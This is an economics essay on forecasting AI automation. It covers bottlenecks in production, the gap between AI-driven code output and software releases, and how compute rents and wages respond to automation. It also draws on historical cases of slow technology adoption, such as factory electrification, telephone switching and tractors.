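By contrast, payments to capital as a whole rose from 33% of business income in 2000 to 42% in 2023. In the model, capital's share falls when machines get cheaper but rises when they take over new tasks. A falling price for last year's AI abilities is therefore little help in predicting AI's future share of the economy.

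This makes revenue a poor measure of how much work machines do. AI companies could perform an immense amount of work and still earn a small part of national income. That small share also limits how much growth further price cuts can bring. A 13-fold annual fall in the cost of answering exam questions does not mean that anything else gets 13 times cheaper, and a forecast that extends the price trend without accounting for the remaining human work will predict growth too early.

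### The case for faster growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. But someone can accept the production function and still expect very fast growth, because the bottlenecks limit growth only while people still do some of the essential work.

As the remaining human work shrinks, the limit on output rises steeply. At σ = 0.3, unlimited automation of 95% of spending raises output 3.6-fold, 99% raises it sevenfold and 99.9% raises it 19-fold. If everything is automated, human labor no longer limits output, as in Hanson's second phase. Jones agrees that large gains come once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which optimists expect to happen soon.

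Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest case, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. According to the post, such robots now need mostly ordinary hardware engineering, plus more data and computing, and developing software that learns general skills is no longer the main obstacle. People might keep some jobs, but a company could expand without those jobs.

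The blogger's main evidence is METR's record of the increasingly long tasks AI can complete, which covers work on a computer, so extending it to physical work is a guess. The post also expects new limits after 2030, mainly in energy. The elasticity would still matter, but it would describe how easily machines can substitute for energy and materials rather than for people.

Optimists can also object to the assumption that the list of tasks is fixed. A firm can sometimes reorganize production to eliminate a difficult step instead of automating it. When farmers cut grain and threshed it separately, they had to gather the stalks into sheaves and carry them to the threshing machine. The combine harvester eliminated that step by cutting and threshing in one pass. Demirer and colleagues make the related point that regrouping the steps of a job can allow small improvements in AI quality to produce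 sudden gains.

Jones and Tonetti allow for part of this. In their model, inventors can find new procedures for an old task, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and later a satellite-guided tractor. But the model doesn't allow for dropping a task altogether or for adding new tasks, which could become weak links themselves.

Another objection is that old elasticities may not apply to AI. Economists estimated them from technologies that each did a narrow range of work, such as the combine harvester, whereas a general-purpose AI can move to whatever task has become the bottleneck. The data series behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent models. *AI and Scale* (2026) also finds no single elasticity between labor and AI. In its model of computer vision, the elasticity falls from above one to below one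 as automation spreads to firms with 60% of employment by 2035. A forecaster who measured it early would overestimate how easily AI could replace labor later.

Defenders of the weak-links argument point out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Jones, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. This history is good evidence that making one kind of work almost free does not transform growth, but weaker evidence about a technology that might do nearly every kind.

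The slow forecast is right only if some essential work stays with people for decades and firms cannot reorganize production to avoid it. The fast forecast requires machines to take over physical as well as cognitive work, including the last few percent that output depends on, without energy, land or materials then limiting growth. Falling token prices do not show which forecast is right, because they mainly reduce the cost of work that machines can already do.

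### More code, few more releases

Software is the best place to look for weak links today, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. They did this for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

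| Weekly output | With all the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. If developers worked the same hours and the tools were free, labor cost would fall by 64% per commit but only 23% per release. A forecast based on the cost of writing code would predict cheap finished software much too early.

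Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of production function, in which each stage from code to release combines the previous stage's output with effort such as review and coordination. Their results fit an elasticity of 0.25, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. If the two inputs have equal weight, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. In this model, a modest improvement near the end of the process can also add more than a large one at the beginning, because it passes through fewer human bottlenecks.

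Some of the gap between 180% and 30% comes from how the two figures were measured. The 180% includes commits by agents working alone, and without those commits the increase was about 140%. The 30% leaves out any effect of those agents on releases, which the researchers could not isolate. The effect on releases also built up gradually, and the estimates cover only weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, so releases may have risen further afterward. Each release may also contain more features than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain.

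Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted Docker, far less than with AI agents, so busy periods probably don't explain most of the increase in coding with agents. They could explain a larger share of the increase in releases, which was smaller.

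App store data suggest another bottleneck after release. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps are poor or users need time to find them.

### Researchers, experiments and computing

Takeoff models depend especially on research, because it produces the next generation of machines. AI research combines the work of researchers with computing for their experiments. If AI supplies a thousand times as many researchers but the computing for experiments stays the same, the production function with equal weights implies that research output only doubles when σ = 0.5, but rises 266-fold when σ = 2, because researchers can then largely make up for the experiments they cannot run.

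Experiments made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT test, and in Dean's scenario they use far more computing than the AI researchers do. But these shares don't measure the elasticity of substitution, or how easily additional thinking can replace computing for experiments. An agent may spend heavily on experiments because it has no alternative, or because it has little reason to save available chips, as METR suspected of its own agents. Measuring substitution would require giving equally good researchers different amounts of computing and seeing how much additional thinking makes up for having less.

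Even with ample computing, a million virtual researchers might not make progress much faster than a thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an Epoch AI report from July, starts from the point that duplicating a factory doubles the output of goods, while duplicating a research team may only produce a worthless second copy of the same paper. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

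Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of researchers need not double the pace. They still assume that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, without end. Trammell replaces this with a ceiling:

> effective research = the smaller of (research inputs available, research inputs that current tools can use in parallel)

This is the production function with an elasticity of zero. Above the ceiling, another researcher adds nothing. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

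The same applies to AI. Every training run includes calculations that need the results of earlier ones. If 40 days of a 100-day project go to steps that must follow one another, unlimited researchers could at best cut the project to 40 days, making it 2.5 times as fast. Faster chips could shorten those steps, but more chips of the same speed could not. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their number grows.

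Trammell calls the means of overcoming these limits parallelization technology. It includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of research inputs, progress accelerates as in the standard models.
- If it lags behind research inputs but improves faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
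- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell does not claim the third case is likely, and still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records immediately. That could raise the ceiling sharply in one jump. Individual AI researchers can also get smarter, which helps even if their number stays the same. But copies of one model currently have similar blind spots, so a hundred of them may contribute less than a smaller, more varied group.

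The counts of digital workers in takeoff models show how many a company can run, which may be far more than it can use. If so, a date for explosive growth based on those counts will be too early, even if each digital researcher is as able and as cheap as the forecast assumes. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past growth rates are little help in estimating how many a company can use. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, for a fixed time to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work.

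## How compute prices and wages respond to automation

Forecasters who compare a machine's cost with a wage usually use today's market prices for both. Both will change if machines start to replace workers in large numbers. Employers will compete for chips, which raises compute rents, and displaced workers will compete for the remaining jobs, which can lower wages.

### Who keeps a 20-fold saving

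Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and new software lets it do work for which employers pay people $40 an hour. At that rent, a chip costs one-twentieth as much as a worker, so every employer has a reason to switch. But if 20 million people do this work and only 2 million chips are available, most employers can't get one. Employers without chips would gain by offering $3 or even $10, so they bid the rent up until it nears $40, where a chip costs as much as a worker.

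At that rent, employers save nothing by switching, and the predicted 20-fold saving goes to the owners of the chips. The chipmaker may take a share by raising its prices, and a developer can keep much of the saving while it is the only one with the software.

A chip bought for $26,000, the price of an H100 in 2025, would earn back its price in 27 days if it rented for $40 an hour. Investors would order as many as they could, so the speed of the transition would depend on how fast manufacturers could make chips and data centers could power them. If the supply grew 2.5-fold a year, machines could do 10% of the work at the start, 25% after one year, 63% after two and all of it after two and a half. The rent would not fall well below $40 until then. It would fall first to the value of the chips' next best use and eventually to the cost of making and running them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios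 for the Transition to AGI*, expect a similar sequence, in which compute may earn very high returns for a while, possibly a long one, and then no more than other capital.

The forecaster who used the $2 rent would correctly predict when the first employers switch, but the date they predict for the last employers would be two and a half years too early.

### Why a capable machine may not get the job

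The true cost of using a chip for one job is what it could have earned at another, which economists call its opportunity cost. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to make and run, and can either draft contracts worth $40 an hour or answer a company's phones, which a receptionist does for $15. Moving the chip from contracts to phones would save $15 an hour but lose $40, so the receptionist keeps the job even though the chip costs less than the receptionist's wage.

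This is the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A country gains by concentrating on the goods where its lead is greatest and buying the rest, even if it could make everything more cheaply. Comparative advantage protects the receptionist only while chips are scarce. Once there are enough chips for all the contracts, the next chip is used to answer phones, and the receptionist has to accept a wage no higher than the chip's rent or find other work.

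*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why specialization breaks down as compute grows. If machines did some kinds of work and people did the rest, the output of machine work would keep growing while the output of human work stayed fixed. Where growth depends on the human work, its price would rise until using compute for it became profitable too. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory does not require both countries to specialize. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

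### Restrepo's model

Restrepo's model starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

> work done = human labor + compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of labor

Restrepo defines AGI as existing when machines can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. That amount can still be enormous, and matching a therapist's human touch, for example, might take so much compute that nobody would pay for it. The work machines actually do therefore depends on the opportunity cost of compute.

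The model also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. What happens to a job then depends on which of two kinds of work it involves:

- Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of this work, or its price, does too. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science.
- Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. It may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

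Restrepo proves that compute eventually does all bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

> output = A × (compute + human labor measured in compute)

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Labor and compute used to make each other more productive, but output is now just the sum of their separate contributions, as in Hanson's model. It is linear in both and grows as fast as compute. If compute is also used for research, output grows faster by a fixed proportion, but its growth explodes only if the supply of compute does.

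The equation also gives a wage rule much like Hanson's:

> wage = compute rent × compute needed to do the person's work

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a person who does the work of ten chips earns $20 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than the rent on the chips that could replace them, because employers would switch to machines if wages were higher. Wages in these jobs are too low to make automation worthwhile because so many people can do the work.

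Labor's share of income then falls toward zero, because compute keeps growing while the amount of human labor doesn't. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would equal 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, thousands of times the 10²¹ that Restrepo gives for all existing computers. Labor's share would fall to half under the formula when computers reached 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the share would fall from half to 1% in five more years.

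Restrepo argues that even if labor's share of income falls to near zero, total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. Workers could, in principle, form a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In an efficient economy, moving them there could not raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument covers workers as a group, and some could still lose badly. It also assumes that the zone would not have to compete with machines for land or energy.

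The path to this outcome depends on whether chips or software is the constraint. If chips are scarce, as in the $40 example, employers automate each task gradually, and the affected workers' wages fall at the same rate as the price of compute until they move to other tasks. If chips are plentiful and software is the constraint, employers switch as soon as the software works, and a worker's wage drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that required the worker's skill.

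### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that compute can replace every kind of work. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so no amount of compute could replace them. But Thompson and colleagues accept that this may not affect the result much, since the economy can grow indefinitely if machines can do enough kinds of work, even if they can't do all of them.

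They are more critical of the assumption that doubling labor and compute doubles output. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even if machines did all the work. People also change what they buy as they get richer, and some may want to keep working because they find it fulfilling.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation could lower wages, as has happened when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

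Their objection to how Restrepo treats compute matters most for a forecast date. Restrepo takes compute growth as given, but investors pay for chips only if they expect a profit. If machines cost far more than people at the remaining tasks and machine costs fall slowly, investors may stop adding compute before automation is complete. As evidence that cost declines have slowed, Thompson and colleagues show that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013.

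Those figures are old and leave out AI chips, and the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has recently fallen much faster. But the objection is sound, because the crossing date depends on how many chips investors buy, which depends on when they expect machines to be worth using.

### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh treat computers and robots as a single stock of capital. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises over time. As long as labor is scarce, people do only the tasks machines can't do and earn more than the machines. Labor loses this advantage when

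> share of tasks automated = capital ÷ (capital + labor)

This happens at 91% when there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor. The table uses Korinek and Suh's equations for that case, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and a fixed amount of capital. Output and wages start at one.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on one unit of capital | Return as a share of the wage |
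|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 16% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Automation raises wages at first, because output grows and people can concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Wages later fall because too many people compete for too few tasks. At the same time, capital has to cover more tasks, so it becomes scarcer and its return rises. The last column shows the cost ratio for an automated task, since one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor. Machines are 100 times cheaper than people when half of all tasks are automated but no cheaper at 91%, even though they are no less productive.

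The table also shows that Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is compatible with Restrepo's result, because wages fall by almost 80% from their peak but only to where they were before any automation. Thompson and colleagues warn that Restrepo's comparison with that earlier level would be little comfort to workers who start near the peak.

More capital can prevent the collapse. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Wages then depend on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks, assuming there are always some left:

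- Up to 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18%, wages collapse to the return on capital.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations start at 1.7% and 4% a year, well within the range where automation raises wages.

If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation that reaches full automation after 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages also collapse in this case, but start rising again after about nine years, when capital has caught up with automation.

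Fixed resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals account for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years.

### Why full automation could also raise wages

In an essay on full automation, Trammell argues that economic theory alone cannot determine whether wages would rise or fall. Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share of it. In almost every model, full automation raises output and lowers labor's share, and either effect can be larger.

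Trammell argues that a person's work can be worth as much as before even if a robot can do it for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do that much work, its owner can charge a lot for it, as chip owners can in the $40 example. Trammell therefore questions the common intuition that nobody would pay the person a decent wage.

The intuition does hold for a single industry, because doubling its output usually lowers its prices. It holds for the whole economy only if adding robots makes everyone less productive, for example by leaving less land and fewer minerals for each worker. Trammell considers this effect weak at present, since only a small share of income goes to natural resources.

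One of Trammell's examples has robots that replace people perfectly, while both need ordinary equipment. Wages settle at a level that depends on how much capital a robot takes. If technology stays the same and capital earns a third of income, the equations give

> final wage ÷ today's wage = (½ × capital per robot ÷ capital per worker today)^(1/3)

If a robot takes 16 times as much capital as a worker uses today, wages double before robots become worth building. If it takes twice as much, wages end up at today's level, and if it takes a quarter as much, wages halve.

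Trammell describes another way wages can fall, even without scarce resources. Investors can put capital into tools that people use or into machines that need no people. If only the machines improve, investors move capital away from workers' tools. If capital's exponent in the production function is one third, making the machines four times as productive halves wages. If workers' tools improve just as fast, wages rise.

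Korinek and Suh differ from Trammell mainly in their assumption about how much capital it takes to replace a worker. Korinek and Suh set one unit of capital equal to one unit of labor in every automated task, which fixes the wage after the collapse. Trammell leaves the amount open and argues that their choice is arbitrary. An equally reasonable model setup could put the final wage almost anywhere.

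Restrepo's wage formula also depends on the unknown amount of computing a job needs, so old estimates of the brain's computing power can be used to predict wages. If a job needs as much computing as a brain, Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a wage between 3 cents and $274 an hour at the October 2026 H100 rent of $2.74. The rent would change too, but nobody can predict the final wage without narrowing that range.

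### A falling wage delays the next crossing

When machines take over one task, the workers who did it look for other work. If their competition lowers the wage for the next task, machines have to become even cheaper before employers automate it.

Suppose bookkeepers who lose their jobs move into office administration and push its wage from $40 an hour to $25. A machine can do the administrative work for $80 an hour. If the machine's cost falls only as fast as GPU prices, it takes two and a half years to reach $40 and more than four to reach $25. If it falls 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Emberson measured for the cost of achieving benchmark scores, the machine takes only about two months longer to reach $25 than $40.

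The first wave of automation can also raise the price of renting compute. If that doubles the cost of the administrative machine to $160, the machine becomes cheaper than a human worker another two and a half years later at the GPU rate of cost decline, or another three months later at the faster rate.

Automation can also raise wages. Cheap bookkeeping may increase the demand for financial advice, and if the bookkeepers can't easily become advisers, advisers' wages rise and machines undercut them sooner. A forecast that holds wages fixed will therefore tend to predict automation too early for work that displaced people can move into and too late for work they can't.

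### Chip supply and rents in 2026

The supply of chips is growing quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains Epoch AI's estimate of 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because a shortage of this memory limits the production of AI chips. It then converts the shipments into chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run.

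Working day and night, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Epoch AI's 2025 count of 7 million digital workers covered far less hardware, because it was for OpenAI alone. The new estimate counts hours worked, not jobs finished, and delays in building data centers could postpone this capacity.

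So much capacity could produce a glut. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of it served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that fifth for $1 trillion, the developers would have to cut prices by 60% to 80%. Lower prices would make machine labor cheaper than human labor sooner for the remaining tasks, but they would also discourage investors from buying more chips.

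Compute was in short supply for most of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. It predicted that the largest models would become more expensive to use and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. The demand figure is rough because it mixes large and small models and includes growth caused by falling prices.

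Anthropic responded to the pressure by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraging use at other times. Quotas limit use without changing the listed price, so list prices understate how scarce computing is.

Rents for older chips rose too, although they normally fall when newer ones appear. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rent for the H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, probably because companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were renting old ones. On October 1, the cloud company Nebius raised its price for the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

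These prices vary by source and from week to week. In mid-October, EconoTimes put the median advertised H100 rent at $3.53, above the $2.74 that customers paid according to one index of actual transactions. September's $3.28 and October's $2.74 come from different indexes, so the difference between them does not show that rents fell.

A 22% rise in chip rents cancels almost nine months of progress at the GPU price trend, but only about four weeks at the 13-fold annual rate. More efficient use of chips can make up for higher rents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

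Rents of $3 or $4 are still far below the wages of most people whose work AI might do. Competition sets the rent at the value of the least valuable use that still gets a chip, so a few very profitable uses don't raise it much until they take up most of the supply. Agents can do some software tasks for about 3% of the human price, but the need for human review, unsuitable tasks and slow adoption limit the number of such profitable uses. If agents could do whole jobs on their own, employers would have far more of these uses, and rents could rise sharply.

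Chipmakers could not meet such a surge quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI noted in May that AI companies' capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the production of computing power would require dramatic changes in the economy.

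## The delay between cheaper machines and their adoption

An employer who finds a machine cheaper than a worker still has to buy it, install it and fit it into the business. Past innovations spread slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites a study of 21 innovations whose use took 15 years to grow from 10% to 90%, and another of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. A few were quicker, such as hybrid corn, which took 4 to 12 years.

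An adoption lag of that length would outweigh most errors in estimating costs. If the cost of machine work falls 13-fold a year, even a thousandfold error in estimating today's cost shifts the date when machines become cheaper than human workers by only 2.7 years. But adoption can also be slow because the machine is cheaper for only a few buyers or too crude for the job, rather than because buyers ignore a cheaper machine.

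### Electric motors in factories

Factory owners deciding whether to replace steam engines with electric motors faced the same kind of choice as employers deciding whether to replace workers with machines. In a typical factory of the 1880s, a steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883 and describes a cost comparison from 1891. By then, electricity was usually cheaper for businesses that needed little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but steam was still cheaper in large factories.

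Electric motors made up less than 5% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The economic historian Paul David made this the best-known example of a technology that spread slowly. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) attribute the delay partly to the price of electricity, which did not fall substantially until 1914 to 1917, as large regional power stations took over from factories' own generators. In their view, the larger reason was that owners had steam- and water-powered plants that still worked, and replacing them was not profitable.

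Owners who bought motors often used them to turn the old shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. They needed this last change before they could arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings with room for overhead cranes.

A comparison of power costs left out most of this gain. Energy was 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product. If it was 2%, saving a quarter of it lowered the total cost by 0.5%. But manufacturers reported that electric drive raised output by 20% to 30% with the same space, machines and workers. A 25% rise in output lowers the non-material cost per unit by 20%. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

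Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright credit rising wages as well as electricity. War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a new reason to reorganize their factories just as electricity made it easier.

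### Telephone switching at AT&T

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch to do this work in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, did not finish replacing its operators at local exchanges until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why a rich company that made its own equipment took so long.

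Automatic telephone switches were not worth buying for roughly their first three decades. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings. By 1917 the switches were as fast and accurate as operators, and the company expected them to save money in large cities. It recommended them to its regional subsidiaries, and its engineers predicted that the switches would reduce the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

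Switching calls was connected to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls for billing, helped confused callers and noticed faults. To do without operators, the company needed new telephones, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings, and it had to teach its customers to dial. Callers in big cities had asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with ten numbers could not transmit. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers.

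Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a model in which each activity of a firm combines its own task with a central one, such as switching:

> cost of an activity = 1 − (α ÷ 2) × number of its two tasks automated − β if both use the same technology

Suppose the saving from automating both tasks, α, is 0.2 and the benefit of having them match, β, is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when both tasks are done by hand. Automating only the central task raises the cost to 0.90 because the tasks no longer match, even though the machine does that task more cheaply than a person. Automating both lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm then has to pay for changing every activity at once. A forecast based only on the cost of the switch and an operator's wage would therefore have predicted adoption too early.

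The slow spread over the six decades after 1917 has a simpler explanation, which is that machines saved much more in cities than in small towns. Operators' work became far more complicated as a network grew, because a network of Q telephones has Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000, and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least begun to switch to machines, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller places. Like the small towns, the bakery in Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision has too little work for a machine to save much.

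AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a lack of competition may explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross argue against this explanation because regulators set prices in a way that rewarded investment in equipment, and because Britain and Australia took as long to automate, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and to 1991 in Australia. But state monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so we can't tell from them how fast competing companies would have moved. Some of AT&T's small rivals did install Strowger's switches early, mainly in rural exchanges where it was hard to provide service around the clock and the alternative to a machine was often no service at night.

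### Tractors and the case for the comparison

American farmers could buy tractors by 1910, but they bought few at first and began buying them faster only after 1940. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Earlier economists had calculated how large a farm had to be for a tractor to pay, and concluded that farmers were too slow to buy them. One economist estimated that in 1929, for every farmer in the corn belt who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

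Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers were not slow at all. In their model, farmers have perfect information, can rent any equipment and face no cost of changing their methods. Each year they choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses, land and labor. Two changes then explain the timing:

- Tractors got better. The average real price hardly changed after 1920, but quality more than doubled by 1955. Early tractors were of little use for growing corn, for example, and a more versatile design that could replace all of a farm's horses came only later.
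- Farm wages rose. They stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labor, so higher wages made horses the more expensive choice.

The researchers set the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, then entered the actual prices, wages and interest rates for the years between. The predicted number of tractors followed the real one closely, but the predicted number of horses fell too fast after 1940. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Its predictions were far too low in every decade when tractor quality was held at its 1910 level instead. These experiments suggest that quality mattered at least as much as wages, although the paper's summary emphasizes wages.

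This is the best historical defense of comparing machine costs with wages. If a correct comparison already predicts slow adoption, a forecaster doesn't need to assume that buyers are stubborn or organizations are slow. Tractors aren't the only example. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey 2018) reports that profitability, the cost of adoption, and fixed differences between industries together explain the adoption rates of 12 industrial innovations very well.

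The defense works better for explaining past adoption than for predicting it. Manuelli and Seshadri knew what wages and tractors were like in each year. A forecaster in 1915 would have had to foresee the Depression, the Second World War and four decades of tractor engineering. The model also takes the improvement of tractors as given, though manufacturers may have improved them partly by learning from early buyers.

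### What one cost leaves out

| Machine | When it was worth buying | Course of adoption | Main explanation of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory motors | About 1891 for small users, after 1914–17 for many large ones | Under 5% in 1899, half in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 | Working steam plants and the need to redesign factories |
| Telephone switches | About 1917 in large cities, decades later in small towns | 32% in 1930, 60% in 1940, complete in 1978 | Linked tasks and small markets |
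| Tractors | 1920s on many farms by older estimates, later by Manuelli and Seshadri's | Slow until 1940, then fast | Poor early tractors and low wages |

None of these machines became cheaper than human labor for all buyers at the same time. A forecaster who used one average cost would have predicted the first purchases too late and the last ones much too early.

Faster price declines shorten some delays more than others. If a machine costs ten times as much per unit of work in a small firm as in a large one, it becomes cheaper than human labor later in the small firm. The gap is eight years if the machine's cost falls as slowly as GPU prices, and 11 months if it falls 13-fold a year. But even if prices had fallen faster, telephone customers would still have had to learn to dial, and factory owners would still have had to rebuild their factories around the motors.

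The cases also show that a machine can be worth buying before it is cheaper. In 1893, a South Carolina textile mill chose the most expensive bid for its electrification because that design would keep the air cleaner, reduce the risk of fire and leave the floor clear.

### Why buyers wait

Equipment that already works is hard to displace because its owner has already paid for it:

> replace it if: its running cost > running cost of the new + purchase cost of the new

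Suppose an old factory makes a product for $8, not counting buildings and machines. A new electric factory could make it for $5, plus $4 for buildings and machines. The owner keeps the old factory because $8 is less than $9. Someone starting from nothing would pay $4 for buildings and machines either way, so they compare $9 with $12 and choose electricity. The new technology therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or new ones open.

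Wages are a running cost that employers can stop paying, but employers have already paid for software, procedures and training designed for people. Software doesn't wear out, so there may never be a natural time to replace it. Companies also need to change the work around a new tool, which is one reason the developers who adopted AI wrote much more code but released only slightly more software.

Skills take time to build. In David's account, architects and engineers learned to design electric factories one building at a time. AT&T spent years on field trials and on studying its rivals' exchanges. After a city switched to dial, its telephone company employed fewer electricians and more electrical engineers.

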